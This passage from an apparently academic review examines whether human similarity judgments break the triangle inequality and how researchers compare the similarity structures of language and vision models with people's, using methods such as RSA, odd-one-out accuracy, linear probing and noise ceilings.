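|---|---|---|---|
| Razor | Knife | Fork | 59.4% |
| Feather | Fur | Bear | 54.3% |
| India | Pakistan | Iran | 49.7% |
| Jamaica | Cuba | Russia | 41.4% |
| Mexico | USA | Canada | 39.3% |
| Spain | France | Switzerland | 27.2% |
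| Mule | Negotiator | Counsellor | 7.6% |

The share was significantly above 25% for 4 of the 19 country triplets, including the triplet of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and for 10 of the 21 other triplets. Chance alone would produce about one such triplet in each list.

The result for countries is fragile. Anyone who gives the lowest rating to A and B, or to B and C, cannot break the rule, because the product is zero. Yearsley and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without those answers, which raised the chance rate to 33%. The number of violations rose to 14 of 21 for the general triplets but fell to 3 of 19 for countries, and the result for countries was no longer significantly above chance (p = 0.067).

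A bigger problem is that the 25% chance rate, which Yearsley and colleagues consider conservative, is for someone who picks all three ratings at random. Someone whose similarities only just obey the rule, with s(A, C) equal to the product, will break it almost half the time if their ratings vary a little from one moment to the next. The triplets were chosen to have two high similarities and a low one, so many of them may be near this limit. Noise could then explain the 41.4% for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia even if everyone's underlying similarities obeyed the rule. Only two of the 40 triplets exceeded 50%, and only razor, knife and fork did so by a clear margin.

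Yearsley and colleagues say their result proves that violations sometimes occur, but doesn't estimate how common they are in triplets that weren't chosen to produce them. They mention a 2011 study by Voorspoels and colleagues in which the highest rate of violations was 0.13%, but that study calculated similarities from lists of features instead of asking people for ratings. A few items may also cause most of the violations. In *Inducing Metric Violations in Human Similarity Judgements*, a set of judgments fitted a Euclidean space well until one carefully constructed stimulus was added.

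### Three explanations

Shifting attention is the simplest way to explain a violation while keeping the idea of a mental space. Suppose countries differ in region and politics, and people divide their attention between the two, with weights that add up to 1. Jamaica and Cuba differ only in politics, so their distance is the weight on politics. Cuba and Russia differ only in region, so their distance is the weight on region. Jamaica and Russia differ in both, so their distance is always 1. With fixed weights, the two shorter distances add up to 1, and the inequality holds. But if people give 90% of their attention to region when they compare Jamaica with Cuba, and 90% to politics when they compare Cuba with Russia, the shorter distances are 0.1 each and add up to 0.2, which violates the inequality. The violation is compatible with a mental space because the changed weights put each comparison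 in a different space, and the triangle inequality applies only to distances within one space.

Yearsley and colleagues object that this explanation comes after the fact, because nothing independently predicts the weights. The circular choices that Goldstone and colleagues found with coloured wedges are good evidence that the weights do shift within a single comparison. But the students in that study seemed to give most weight to the dimension on which the two options differed most, whereas the explanation of the Cuba example assumes that people favour the dimension on which two countries agree. Explaining both results would require a rule that predicts when people favour the dimension of difference and when they favour the dimension of agreement.

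Feature matching, as in Tversky's contrast model, can explain the violation without a shift of attention, because Cuba shares one set of features with Jamaica and a different set with Russia. The explanation depends on shared features. If people counted only distinctive features, with equal weight for both items, dissimilarity would always satisfy the triangle inequality. Yearsley and colleagues object that the contrast model, too, can produce violations only with suitably chosen weights.

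They prefer a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but not its physics, which Pothos, one of them, had proposed with others in 2013. It represents a concept as a line, plane or larger subspace in a many-dimensional space. In the simplest case, every concept is a line, and the similarity of two concepts is the squared cosine of the angle between them. For example, "in the Caribbean" and "communist" could be at right angles, with Jamaica along the first, Russia along the second, and Cuba halfway between. Cuba's similarity to each of the others is then cos² 45° = 0.5, and the similarity of Jamaica and Russia is cos² 90° = 0. This breaks the rule, because 0 is less than the product of Cuba's two similarities, 0.25.

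Yearsley and colleagues argue that the violation follows from this representation without further assumptions. But they chose the angles to express the intuition they wanted to explain, and they acknowledge that they cannot yet derive such a representation from data. The simple case is less unusual than its name suggests, since researchers who study AI models routinely measure similarity with the cosine of an angle.

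### One set of vectors, two verdicts

As before, 1 − cosine breaks the triangle inequality when three of a model's vectors are at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, which are also the angles of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia in the quantum example. But other ways of turning the same cosines into distances can give a different verdict:

| Distance | Each short side | Sum of short sides | Long side | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
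| 1 − cosine | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1 | Broken |
| Angle | 45° | 90° | 90° | Holds |
| Straight line between vectors of length 1 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 1.41 | Holds |
| −ln(cosine), from Shepard's law | 0.35 | 0.69 | Infinite | Broken |

All four distances rank the pairs of items in the same order, so they predict the same odd one out in every triplet, and we can't use an odd-one-out task to determine which of them corresponds to human dissimilarity. If human dissimilarity corresponds to the angle, the model will always satisfy the triangle inequality, whatever it has learned. But it can easily violate Shepard's version if people's similarity ratings correspond to cosines.

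*Similarity Field Theory* (2025) gives the example of a lion, a domestic cat and a household pet. The cat is very similar to both of the others, but a lion makes a poor pet. It presents this as a reason to relax the metric axioms, while allowing the similarities to be cosines in a single space. Cosines do have a lower limit of their own. If both high similarities are 0.8, the third must be at least

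0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28

where 0.6 is the sine of the same angle. Shepard's version would require 0.64. One fixed vector per item therefore leaves a good deal of room for the pattern that Tversky described.

Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, tried using many vectors per item. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write 50 phrases about each country and used BERT to turn every phrase into a vector. To get the distance from country X to country Y, they found the nearest Y phrase for each X phrase and took the largest of these distances. For triplets of countries that 198 people had rated in pairs, they then calculated

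s(x, y) · s(y, z) − s(x, z)

which is positive when a triplet breaks the rule. (Their text gives the sign the wrong way round, but this does not affect the correlations.) The values from people's ratings correlated at 0.446 with those from the phrases, 0.433 with those from a method based on conditional probabilities, and 0.351 with those from a single BERT vector per country.

This is weak evidence that the model violates the triangle inequality where people do. Any model that predicts the three similarities fairly well will also predict this combination of them, even if no triplet violates the inequality. The distance from X to Y also obeys the inequality whenever the distances between phrases do, so any violations must come from the step that turns distances into similarities.

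Researchers can avoid choosing a distance between vectors by asking a language model for ratings, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends for similarity in general. They would still have to decide what the ends of the scale mean, as they do with people. A model might also compare things in different respects than people do. In a few examples from *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people matched a cat with "meow", by association, while language models matched it with a rat, by type. Someone who accepts both links will rate a cat as similar to a rat and to "meow", but a rat and "meow" as dissimilar, which can violate the triangle inequality. A model that rates only the cat and the rat as similar would satisfy it only because its ratings leave out a connection that people make.

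### Analogies that do not chain

Chen and colleagues also tested the triangle inequality on relations. "Nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" is a good analogy because both relations involve care. "Mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole" is also good, because both link parent and offspring. But "nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole" is poor. They constructed 12 such triads and collected 20 ratings of each analogy, on a scale from 1 to 7, from a group of 60 people. The two analogies that included the middle pair, such as mother and baby, averaged 5.44 and 5.43, and the third averaged 2.99.

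High, high and low ratings do not break the rule by themselves. But if we rescale the averages as Yearsley and colleagues did, they become 0.74, 0.74 and 0.33. The product of the first two is 0.55, more than the third, so the averages break Shepard's version of the rule. The averages may not describe any individual, though, because each person rated only one analogy from each triad. If half the participants think of a mother as a carer and half as a parent, the averages can break the rule even though every person obeys it.

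Chen and colleagues then calculated the same similarities from word2vec and a similar system, GloVe. They represented the relation between two words by the difference between their vectors, and compared relations by cosine. The three kinds of analogy did not differ significantly in either system. Chen and colleagues concluded that geometry would prevent even better word vectors from solving the problem. But cosines of 0.74, 0.74 and 0.33 are possible, because when two of the cosines are 0.74, the third can be as low as about 0.10. At least for the average ratings, these systems failed because of the particular vectors they had learned, and other vectors could do better.

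Their method relies on the parallelogram model of analogy. To complete "king is to queen as man is to …", the model subtracts king from queen, adds the result to man, and picks the nearest word, which should be "woman". In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths found that this model predicted people's most common answers fairly well, but that closeness to one of the given words better predicted the full range of answers.

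*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may be poor at producing analogies but good at recognising them. Liu and colleagues gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and had 390 people rate both the models' answers and human answers. Five of the six models received higher average ratings than people, though the largest difference was 0.18 points on a 7-point scale. The advantage came from people's many weak answers, and it disappeared when only the most common answers were compared. The models' answers tended to be rated higher than the human answers when they came closer to completing a parallelogram of GloVe vectors.

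This supports the parallelogram as a description of good analogies, but it does not resolve the problem of the triads, because Liu and colleagues did not test the triangle inequality. The fit is also weak. The cosine between the word the parallelogram predicted and the word actually given correlated with people's ratings at only 0.16, or 0.24 after Liu and colleagues adjusted the vectors to form better parallelograms.

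They also looked for parallelograms in the internal vectors of the four open-weight models. Parallelogram alignment in these vectors predicted people's ratings much less well than alignment in GloVe (standardised coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe). So the models could produce analogies that people liked without an obvious parallelogram in their own vectors. A researcher who examined only the vectors would have underestimated how well the models' answers matched human judgments.

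People and models also sometimes understood the first pair differently. Given "diary is to person as biography is to …", people tended to answer "author", because a person writes a diary, while the models answered "subject", because a diary is about a person. Both relations are valid, but the raters preferred "author". The middle pair of a triad needs two such readings, so people and models could both break the triangle inequality, but on different triads.

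## Scoring the agreement between a model and people

Most studies that compare models with people set aside asymmetries and violations of the triangle inequality. They assume one similarity for each pair of items and summarize the agreement in a single score. To interpret that score, we need to know where the model's similarities came from and how high the score could have been.

### Reading a model's vectors or asking it

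Researchers can either compare a model's internal vectors or prompt the model for similarity judgments. For closed models like ChatGPT, prompting is often the only option because the companies do not release the vectors. Studdiford and colleagues prefer prompting for open models too, because nobody has a general rule for which part of a language model to compare with people, and because prompting gives people and models nearly the same test.

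A model's answers and its vectors can give quite different similarities. When Du and colleagues used both, the results correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Llama's answers and vectors match human similarities about equally well (0.51 and 0.49), so the two must capture partly different aspects of those similarities. Llama's three correlations imply that the best weighted sum of the two would match people at about 0.57, better than either alone.

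One likely reason for the disagreement is that a cosine treats every direction in the vector space as equally relevant, whereas a question can make a model draw on only some of them. Answers also depend on abilities that have little to do with similarity, such as following instructions. *Cat, Rat, Meow* illustrates this with 32 small and mid-sized language models and 2,539 triplets of words. For each triplet, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The score is the share of triplets on which a model agrees with the majority, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for two families of instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following instructions:

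| Model | Parameters | Score from vectors | Score from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 79% | 79% |

The smallest models' answers are no better than guesses, but their vectors match people about as well as the larger models' vectors do. A model can therefore score low when prompted even if its geometry is human-like. The vector scores are slightly too high, however, because each comes from the layer that scored best on these same triplets.

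A model's answers can also change with the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), the source of the GPT-3 finding that De Deyne cited, estimated the similarity structure of 30 items in two ways, from lists of their features and from triplets. The structure was consistent across the two methods for people but not for the models. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) likewise says that human structure stays consistent even across cultures, while that of language models varies with the task. Newer models may be more consistent, but a score from one kind of question is weak evidence about how a model would answer another kind.

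### Representational similarity analysis

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 to compare brain recordings with computer models. It works equally well for judgments:

1. Choose n items and obtain a human similarity for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Obtain the model's similarity for the same pairs, for example as cosines.
3. Write both sets as lists, with the pairs in the same order, and leave out each item's similarity to itself.
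4. Correlate the two lists, using either the values (Pearson's correlation) or only their ranks (Spearman's).

Like Shepard and Chipman's approach, RSA compares only the relations among items. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* takes high correlations between tables of these relations as a sign that two systems have a similar internal organisation. A small example shows that the tables may correlate highly even when the systems have little in common.

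Suppose people rate the similarity of a dog, a cat, a horse, a hammer, a saw and a drill. Model A separates the animals from the tools but makes no distinctions within either group. Model B also separates the two groups, but within each group it ranks the similarities in the reverse of the order people give.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Dog and horse | 6 | 1 | 7 |
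| Cat and horse | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Hammer and saw | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Hammer and drill | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Saw and drill | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Each of the nine mixed pairs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Correlation with people, all 15 pairs** | | **0.98** | **0.90** |

Model A correlates with the human ratings at 0.98 (0.96 with ranks), although it does not distinguish a dog from a horse. Model B reaches 0.90 even though it reverses every fine distinction. Both scores are high because the gap between animals and tools accounts for 95% of the variance in the human ratings, leaving only 5% for differences among the animals and among the tools.

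This happens with real data too. In the study of 92 images, neural networks predicted the judgments better than lists of features did, but no better than models built from category labels. Researchers should therefore report the correlation within each category as well as over all pairs, and show how well category labels alone would do. Over the six within-group pairs, Model B's correlation is −1, and Model A's is undefined because it gives all six pairs the same similarity.

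A score within categories also needs its own noise ceiling. Suppose random error contributes a variance of 0.5 to the human ratings. The total variance is 7.6 over all 15 pairs but only 0.92 over the six within-group pairs. The highest correlation that a perfect model could expect is the square root of the share that is not error:

All pairs: √(1 − 0.5/7.6) = 0.97

Within-group pairs: √(1 − 0.5/0.92) = 0.67

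In this example, a correlation of 0.6 within categories would be close to the best possible, while a correlation of 0.9 over all pairs would be lower than category labels achieve.

### Odd-one-out accuracy

For odd-one-out data, researchers can score each choice directly. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of images in a triplet and counted the image left out of the most similar pair as the model's choice. They defined the model's accuracy as the share of triplets in which this choice matches the human one, and called it zero-shot accuracy when the model's vectors have not been adjusted to fit human data.

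To turn the similarities S into probabilities, researchers use Hebart and colleagues' formula for the THINGS choices with one addition, a temperature T:

P(k) = exp(S_ij / T) / [exp(S_ij / T) + exp(S_ik / T) + exp(S_jk / T)]

P(k) is the probability that item k is the odd one out. In this formula, called a softmax, a lower T makes the model more consistently pick the item outside the most similar pair. For example, suppose a model describes pictures with two numbers, one for being an animal and one for being brown. A brown dog is (1, 2), a white cat (1, 0) and a brown drill (0, 2). The cosines are 0.45 for the dog and cat, 0.89 for the dog and drill, and 0 for the cat and drill. The model is therefore most likely to pick the cat as the odd one out, whereas most people would pick the drill. The probability of picking the cat is 49% at T = 1 and 99% at T = 0.1.

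Temperature never changes which choice is most likely, so it does not affect accuracy. It matters when researchers want a model to be as inconsistent as people. Avitan and Golan, for example, adjusted the temperature for each model so that its simulated answers would vary as much as human ones.

Because chance is 33.3% and the ceiling is about two thirds, a raw accuracy on THINGS is hard to interpret. A clearer figure is how far the model gets from chance to the ceiling:

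(accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

With a ceiling of 67.2%, an accuracy of 50% is about halfway, and 60% is 79% of the way.

Random triplets have the same weakness as correlations over all pairs. Model A would answer 18 of the 20 triplets of animals and tools correctly and have to guess only on the two that contain only animals or only tools. Such triplets are much rarer in THINGS. If its objects were split evenly among 27 categories, the number that Mahner and colleagues use, only one random triplet in 729 would contain three objects from the same category. Accuracy on random triplets therefore barely measures whether a model distinguishes breeds of dog or kinds of saw as people do. To test that, researchers would have to draw all three objects from the same category.

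### Linear probing

The model that picked the cat as the odd one out did represent cats and dogs as animals, but colour outweighed this. If we multiply the animal number by 3 and halve the colour number, the dog becomes (3, 1), the cat (3, 0) and the drill (0, 1). The dot products are now 9 for the dog and cat, 1 for the dog and drill, and 0 for the cat and drill, so the drill becomes the odd one out.

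Linear probing finds such adjustments automatically. It multiplies every vector x by the same matrix W, which can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers, and it defines similarity as

S_ij = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j)

Muttenthaler and colleagues choose W to minimise

−(1/n) Σ log P(human choice) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is small when the softmax gives high probabilities to the choices people made in the n triplets. The second term penalises large entries in W to prevent it from fitting chance patterns in the data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, like those from VGG-16, W has about 16.8 million entries, more than three times the number of human choices in THINGS, so overfitting is a real danger. Researchers therefore fit W on some of the objects and measure accuracy on triplets made only of other objects.

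A probe can only reweight information already in the vectors. If the vectors did not encode whether something is an animal, no matrix could bring the dog and cat together on that basis. But a good score after probing shows only that a suitable reweighting exists, not that the model uses it.

Avitan and Golan used 20 vision models to test how much the probe's freedom affects accuracy. They compared the original vectors with vectors transformed by three kinds of W: one that only rescales each number, one that compresses the vectors to ten dimensions, and one with no restrictions. Accuracy rose at each step, in that order. With an unrestricted W, several models came close to the noise ceiling, and no single model did significantly better than all the others. Whether such scores can still identify the features behind human choices is a separate question.

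### What vision models achieve

Muttenthaler and colleagues applied these methods to dozens of vision models, using 1.46 million choices from an earlier release of THINGS. They also ran RSA on two sets of photographs, one of 118 and one of 144. Twenty people had arranged each set by similarity. A model's accuracy at classifying images hardly predicted its zero-shot accuracy on THINGS (r = 0.099). Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and architecture made little difference. Training mattered much more. For example, networks of identical design scored substantially differently when trained for different objectives.

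Probing raised the scores, and a W fitted to the THINGS choices also improved the match with both sets of arranged photographs. Since the people, pictures and task were all different, this is good evidence that the probe had captured something general about how people judge similarity. The best models, trained on captioned images or on an especially large collection of labelled ones, reached 60% to 61.5% on THINGS, about 80% of the way from chance to the ceiling of 67.2%. A statistical model fitted directly to human choices reached 64%, or 91% of the way. The captioned-image models scored similarly even though their training collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap.

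They then kept only the triplets that the statistical model predicted correctly, and sorted them by the dimension that best explained each choice. This revealed differences that a single average hides. Most models did well on food and animals but worse on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. The ranking of models also changed between dimensions. Before probing, models trained on captioned images represented animals well but were among the worst on vehicles.

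These results at least partly support the claim that models' judgments match people's. They are also relevant to whether models and people share features, because simple linear formulas could recover the most important human dimensions from most models' vectors, explaining over 70% of the variance in each dimension. A model must contain this information to share the features, but it may contain the information and still rely on other information instead.

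VGG-16 relies to a large extent on different features from people, giving more weight to how objects look. Mahner and colleagues found this by describing the network's similarities with 70 dimensions and people's with 68, then having two experts label each dimension without knowing whether it came from the network or from people. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captioned images. The best-matching pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, and it took 40 of the network's dimensions to explain 95% as much of the human similarities as all 70 did. The overall correlation of 0.55 therefore reflects a broad but imperfect correspondence. It is evidence that the network's similarity judgments moderately match people's, but the dimensions are evidence against fully shared features.

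Du and colleagues' results support both of the weaker claims to some extent, since many of the dimensions behind ChatGPT's and Gemini's choices correspond to human ones. However, the 66 dimensions describe the models less completely than they describe people, so the comparison misses some of what determines the models' choices. The dimensions predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT's choices, against a noise ceiling of 65.1%, and 63.4% of Gemini's, against 73.8%. Both results are about 74% of the way from chance to the ceiling, compared with 91% for people.

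Categories may also account for much of the agreement. Du and colleagues used each object's weights on the dimensions to assign it to one of 18 broad categories. They assigned 83% of objects correctly with ChatGPT's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's. Several of the dimensions that appeared only in the human data, such as being tubular, spherical or red, cut across these categories. Du and colleagues don't report scores within categories, so it is hard to know how well the models would match people there. They also didn't test whether the models use the concepts in new inferences, which their conclusion about human-like conceptual representations would require.

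### Judging sounds, colours and tastes from text

Language models can match some human judgments about things that they have never perceived. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of sounds, colours and tastes. They described each stimulus in text, for example by giving a tone's frequency or the code that computers use for a colour, and averaged ten ratings per pair. These are the highest correlations they report with human ratings:

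| Judgment | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

Memorised ratings cannot explain the result for pitch, because the human data were new. Marjieh and colleagues also shifted the frequencies slightly so that they no longer matched standard musical notes, and the correlation for GPT-4 rose to 0.95.

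They conclude that GPT-4 is on a par with human performance for pitch and consonants, where the ratings of two halves of the participants correlated at 0.95 and 0.63 respectively. But a perfect model could exceed these correlations, because both halves are noisy. A model that predicted the true average ratings exactly would correlate with the measured ratings at the square root of their reliability, which is at least 0.97 for pitch and √0.63 = 0.79 for consonants. GPT-4 is close to this limit for pitch, but its correlation of 0.57 for consonants is well short of it.

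The scores are strong evidence of matching judgments for pitch, loudness and colour. They are much weaker evidence of shared features, because a model can calculate that one frequency is double another, while a person hears that the two notes are an octave apart. GPT-4 mentioned the octave in its explanations for 10 of the 13 pairs with this ratio. To test how much colour similarity depends on the codes, Marjieh and colleagues replaced them with other descriptions. The correlation fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.79 with colour names and 0.77 with images, but it fell to 0.53 when the model saw only words that people associate with each colour.

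A second experiment shows that a model can match people's similarity judgments well without drawing the same boundaries between concepts, even in a task as simple as naming colours. People and models chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers. People in a separate laboratory study scored 0.73 to 0.75 against the same speakers. GPT-4's most frequent answer was "turquoise" for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people.

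Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. Models without sensory experience reproduced the features of concepts that do not depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do. This is compatible with the results for pitch and colour, because a frequency or a colour code contains most of the information needed to compare two stimuli, whereas a word such as "rose" contains no measurements of the flower's smell.

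### Model size and instruction tuning

Studdiford and colleagues asked which properties of a language model lead to a better match with people. They put 35,000 questions to each of 77 models, all of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?", and turned the answers into a map with 30 dimensions. They then moved, rotated and rescaled the map to bring each object as close as possible to its position on the human map. The score is

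R² = 1 − (remaining squared distances) / (total squared variation in the human map)

This procedure, called Procrustes analysis, is stricter than linear probing because a rotation, unlike an unrestricted W, cannot change which objects are closest to each other.

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a high score. Larger models also scored higher (r = 0.45 with the number of parameters), but size did not improve the prediction once the analysis included properties such as the length of the models' internal vectors. The results for 213 emotion words were similar.

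Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's. Since they obtained all the scores by asking questions, tuning could instead have made the models better at answering. *Cat, Rat, Meow* can partly separate these explanations because it also has scores from vectors. In Qwen 2.5, tuning raised the vector scores from about 66% to 79%, so it seems to have changed the geometry of the representations. In the three Llama models, it added only one or two points. Larger models scored higher on answers but not on vectors. At least up to about nine billion parameters, they may mostly be better at expressing similarities that smaller models also represent.

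Two comparisons in the study make it hard to treat the score as a measure of how human-like a model's concepts are. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than some of the open models, though it is far more capable than they are. FastText, an older system of the same kind as word2vec, scored high even though it cannot answer a question or draw an inference, so a high score is possible without conceptual alignment.

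The study reports scores within categories, which is rare. Models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. The exact values should be treated with caution because a rotation in 30 dimensions has 435 adjustable angles. When a category has only a few objects, such a rotation can bring almost any two maps fairly close together.

### What counts as human-level agreement

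Several of the models in *Cat, Rat, Meow* agree with the human majority on 82% of triplets, the same as the average person. The paper calls this human-level alignment. But 82% is not a noise ceiling, because a model that had learned exactly what most people think would agree with the majority nearly every time. The average person scores lower because people have their own views and make slips. On THINGS, by contrast, researchers score models against individual answers, so even a perfect model could reach only about 68%.

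The models also poorly predicted which triplets people disagree on. *Cat, Rat, Meow* compared how strongly people agreed on each triplet with how much closer one word's vector was than the other's. The correlation was below 0.4 for every model and did not improve with model size. A model can therefore pick the popular answer as often as a typical person does without distinguishing obvious cases from contested ones.

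Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, ran into a more serious problem with human disagreement. They built a public website where 115 people made 2,875 comparisons, each time choosing which of two pairs of items was more similar. The items were words, images or a mixture of the two. They tested 12 embedding models, which turn words or images into vectors for uses like search. Seven text models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons, and five multimodal models, which handle both text and images, agreed on 52% to 57%. Chance is 50%. The multimodal models were all versions of CLIP or SigLIP, which are several years old.

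Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models match human judgments only partially. The models' share of the shortfall depends on the kind of comparison, because the number of human answers varied. Each comparison between two pairs of words had about nine human answers, and each between two pairs of images had about ten. The 672 mixed comparisons averaged only 1.4, so for most of them the "majority" was one person's answer.

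Where a comparison had exactly two answers, which must nearly always have been a mixed one, the two people agreed only 52.8% of the time. We can work out what this implies for the noise ceiling. If a share p of people choose the first pair, two people agree with probability ½ + ½(2p − 1)², and the best possible prediction of one person's answer is right with probability ½ + ½|2p − 1|. Averaged over all comparisons, the best accuracy is therefore at most

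½ + ½√(2 × 0.528 − 1) = 0.62

The multimodal models scored 52% to 56% on mixed comparisons, where chance is 50%. Because people often disagreed with each other, the models' margin above chance could be up to half of what was achievable. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 161 comparisons. People probably disagreed so much because Li and colleagues paired the words at random, so people often had to judge which of two unrelated pairs was less unrelated.

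The results for words are more informative. The multimodal models did worst on these, some scoring below 50%, while the text models scored 57% to 69% on the same 100 comparisons. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain. The gap between the two groups is harder to attribute to noise in the human answers.

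## Finding out whether a high score means shared features

A model may match people's similarity judgments almost up to the noise ceiling, even within categories, and still use different features, because many features vary together in most sets of pictures. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the example of two models that process photographs of faces, one using only the hair and the other only the eyes. If people with similar hair also happen to have similar eyes, the two models will produce much the same distances between the faces.

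### The same distances from different features

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call such an overlap a second-order confound. An ordinary confound only helps to predict the category, as snow helps to predict "wolf", while a second-order confound also reproduces how similar the categories are to each other. Photo backgrounds would be a second-order confound if the similarity between any two animals in a set roughly matched the similarity between their backgrounds.

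Their first demonstration describes each item with just two numbers. One system's similarities depend on the Euclidean distance between items, and the other's on the angle between them. Both systems received two sets of items, each with two clusters:

| Set | Centres of the clusters | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
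| Dogs and aeroplanes | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

In the first set, items that are far apart also lie in different directions, so the two systems' similarities correlate highly. In the second, the clusters are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, so the system that uses angles no longer separates them. The correlation is low even though neither system has changed. A high RSA score therefore describes two systems on a particular set of items and may not hold for other items.

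The next demonstration used two copies of VGG-16 and photographs from ten categories, such as dogs, ships and aeroplanes:

1. Train the first copy on the ordinary photographs and measure how far apart it places the ten categories.
2. Find ten positions in the picture frame whose distances from each other correlate with those distances at above 0.9.
3. Assign one position to each category, and change a single pixel there in all of its photographs.
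4. Train the second copy on the marked photographs.

The second copy learned to rely on the pixel. It classified marked photographs perfectly but performed close to chance without the pixel. Yet on marked photographs, its geometry matched the first copy's about as well as two normally trained copies match each other. The match was much worse when the pixel positions did not follow the first copy's distances.

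Dujmović and colleagues then compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. For macaques, they arranged small white patches so that the distances between them followed the distances in the recordings. A network that relied on the patches matched the recordings as well as a network that had learned from natural photographs. For humans, they placed the patches by category, without copying any distances from the brain. Patches for animate things were close together and away from those for inanimate things, and faces and bodies were separated in the same way within the animate group. A network that relied on these patches matched the human recordings as well as an ordinary network did.

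The human case is the most worrying, because many natural features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats are more alike in shape, colour and texture than either is to a ship, so a model that used only one of these features could still score well. However, Dujmović and colleagues introduced all the confounds themselves, and they acknowledge they have not shown that natural confounds explain any published score. Mahner and colleagues provide better evidence that the problem arises in practice. They found that people and the VGG-16 network often chose the same odd one out for different reasons.

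A low score can be misleading too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used RSA to compare small networks that had learned features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed a hard feature (whether a sum was odd or even) scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. Distances between vectors mostly reflect the features that vary most in them, and a feature can be essential to a network's behavior but vary little.

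### A network that learned only eight categories

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that a network can match human similarity judgments very well after learning to make only a few broad distinctions. They created the categories automatically from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.26 million photographs with 1,000 category labels:

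1. Turn every photograph into a vector with CLIP, and find the three directions along which the vectors vary most.
2. Split the photographs at the median along each direction. Three splits give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes.
3. Train a fairly simple network from scratch to predict the class of each photograph.
4. Use RSA to compare its vectors with the 66 human dimensions for 1,484 THINGS objects. The other 370 objects serve only to choose the best layer.

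A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. But the eight-class network matched human similarities better than an otherwise identical network trained on all 1,000. It also scored higher than every ready-made model tested, including CLIP itself, though Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for significance. Larger networks of three other designs also did at least as well with coarse labels as with 1,000 categories. Training with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training data, still produced a better match than training with 1,000 categories on the full set.

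Labels from DINOv3, a model that learned from images alone, also beat the 1,000 categories once there were at least eight classes, so what CLIP learned from human captions is unlikely to be the full explanation. Eight classes also beat the 1,000 categories when they were based on three distinctions that Mehta and Bonner chose by hand: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. But not every coarse division works. In comparisons with brain recordings, networks that learned classes based on raw pixel values did worse than an untrained network.

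Human concepts are finer than this. People can tell a spaniel from a terrier, and Mehta and Bonner note that such recognition requires learning more than a few broad distinctions. The score probably depends mostly on broad distinctions, as in the six-item example, where a model that only separated animals from tools correlated with people at 0.98.

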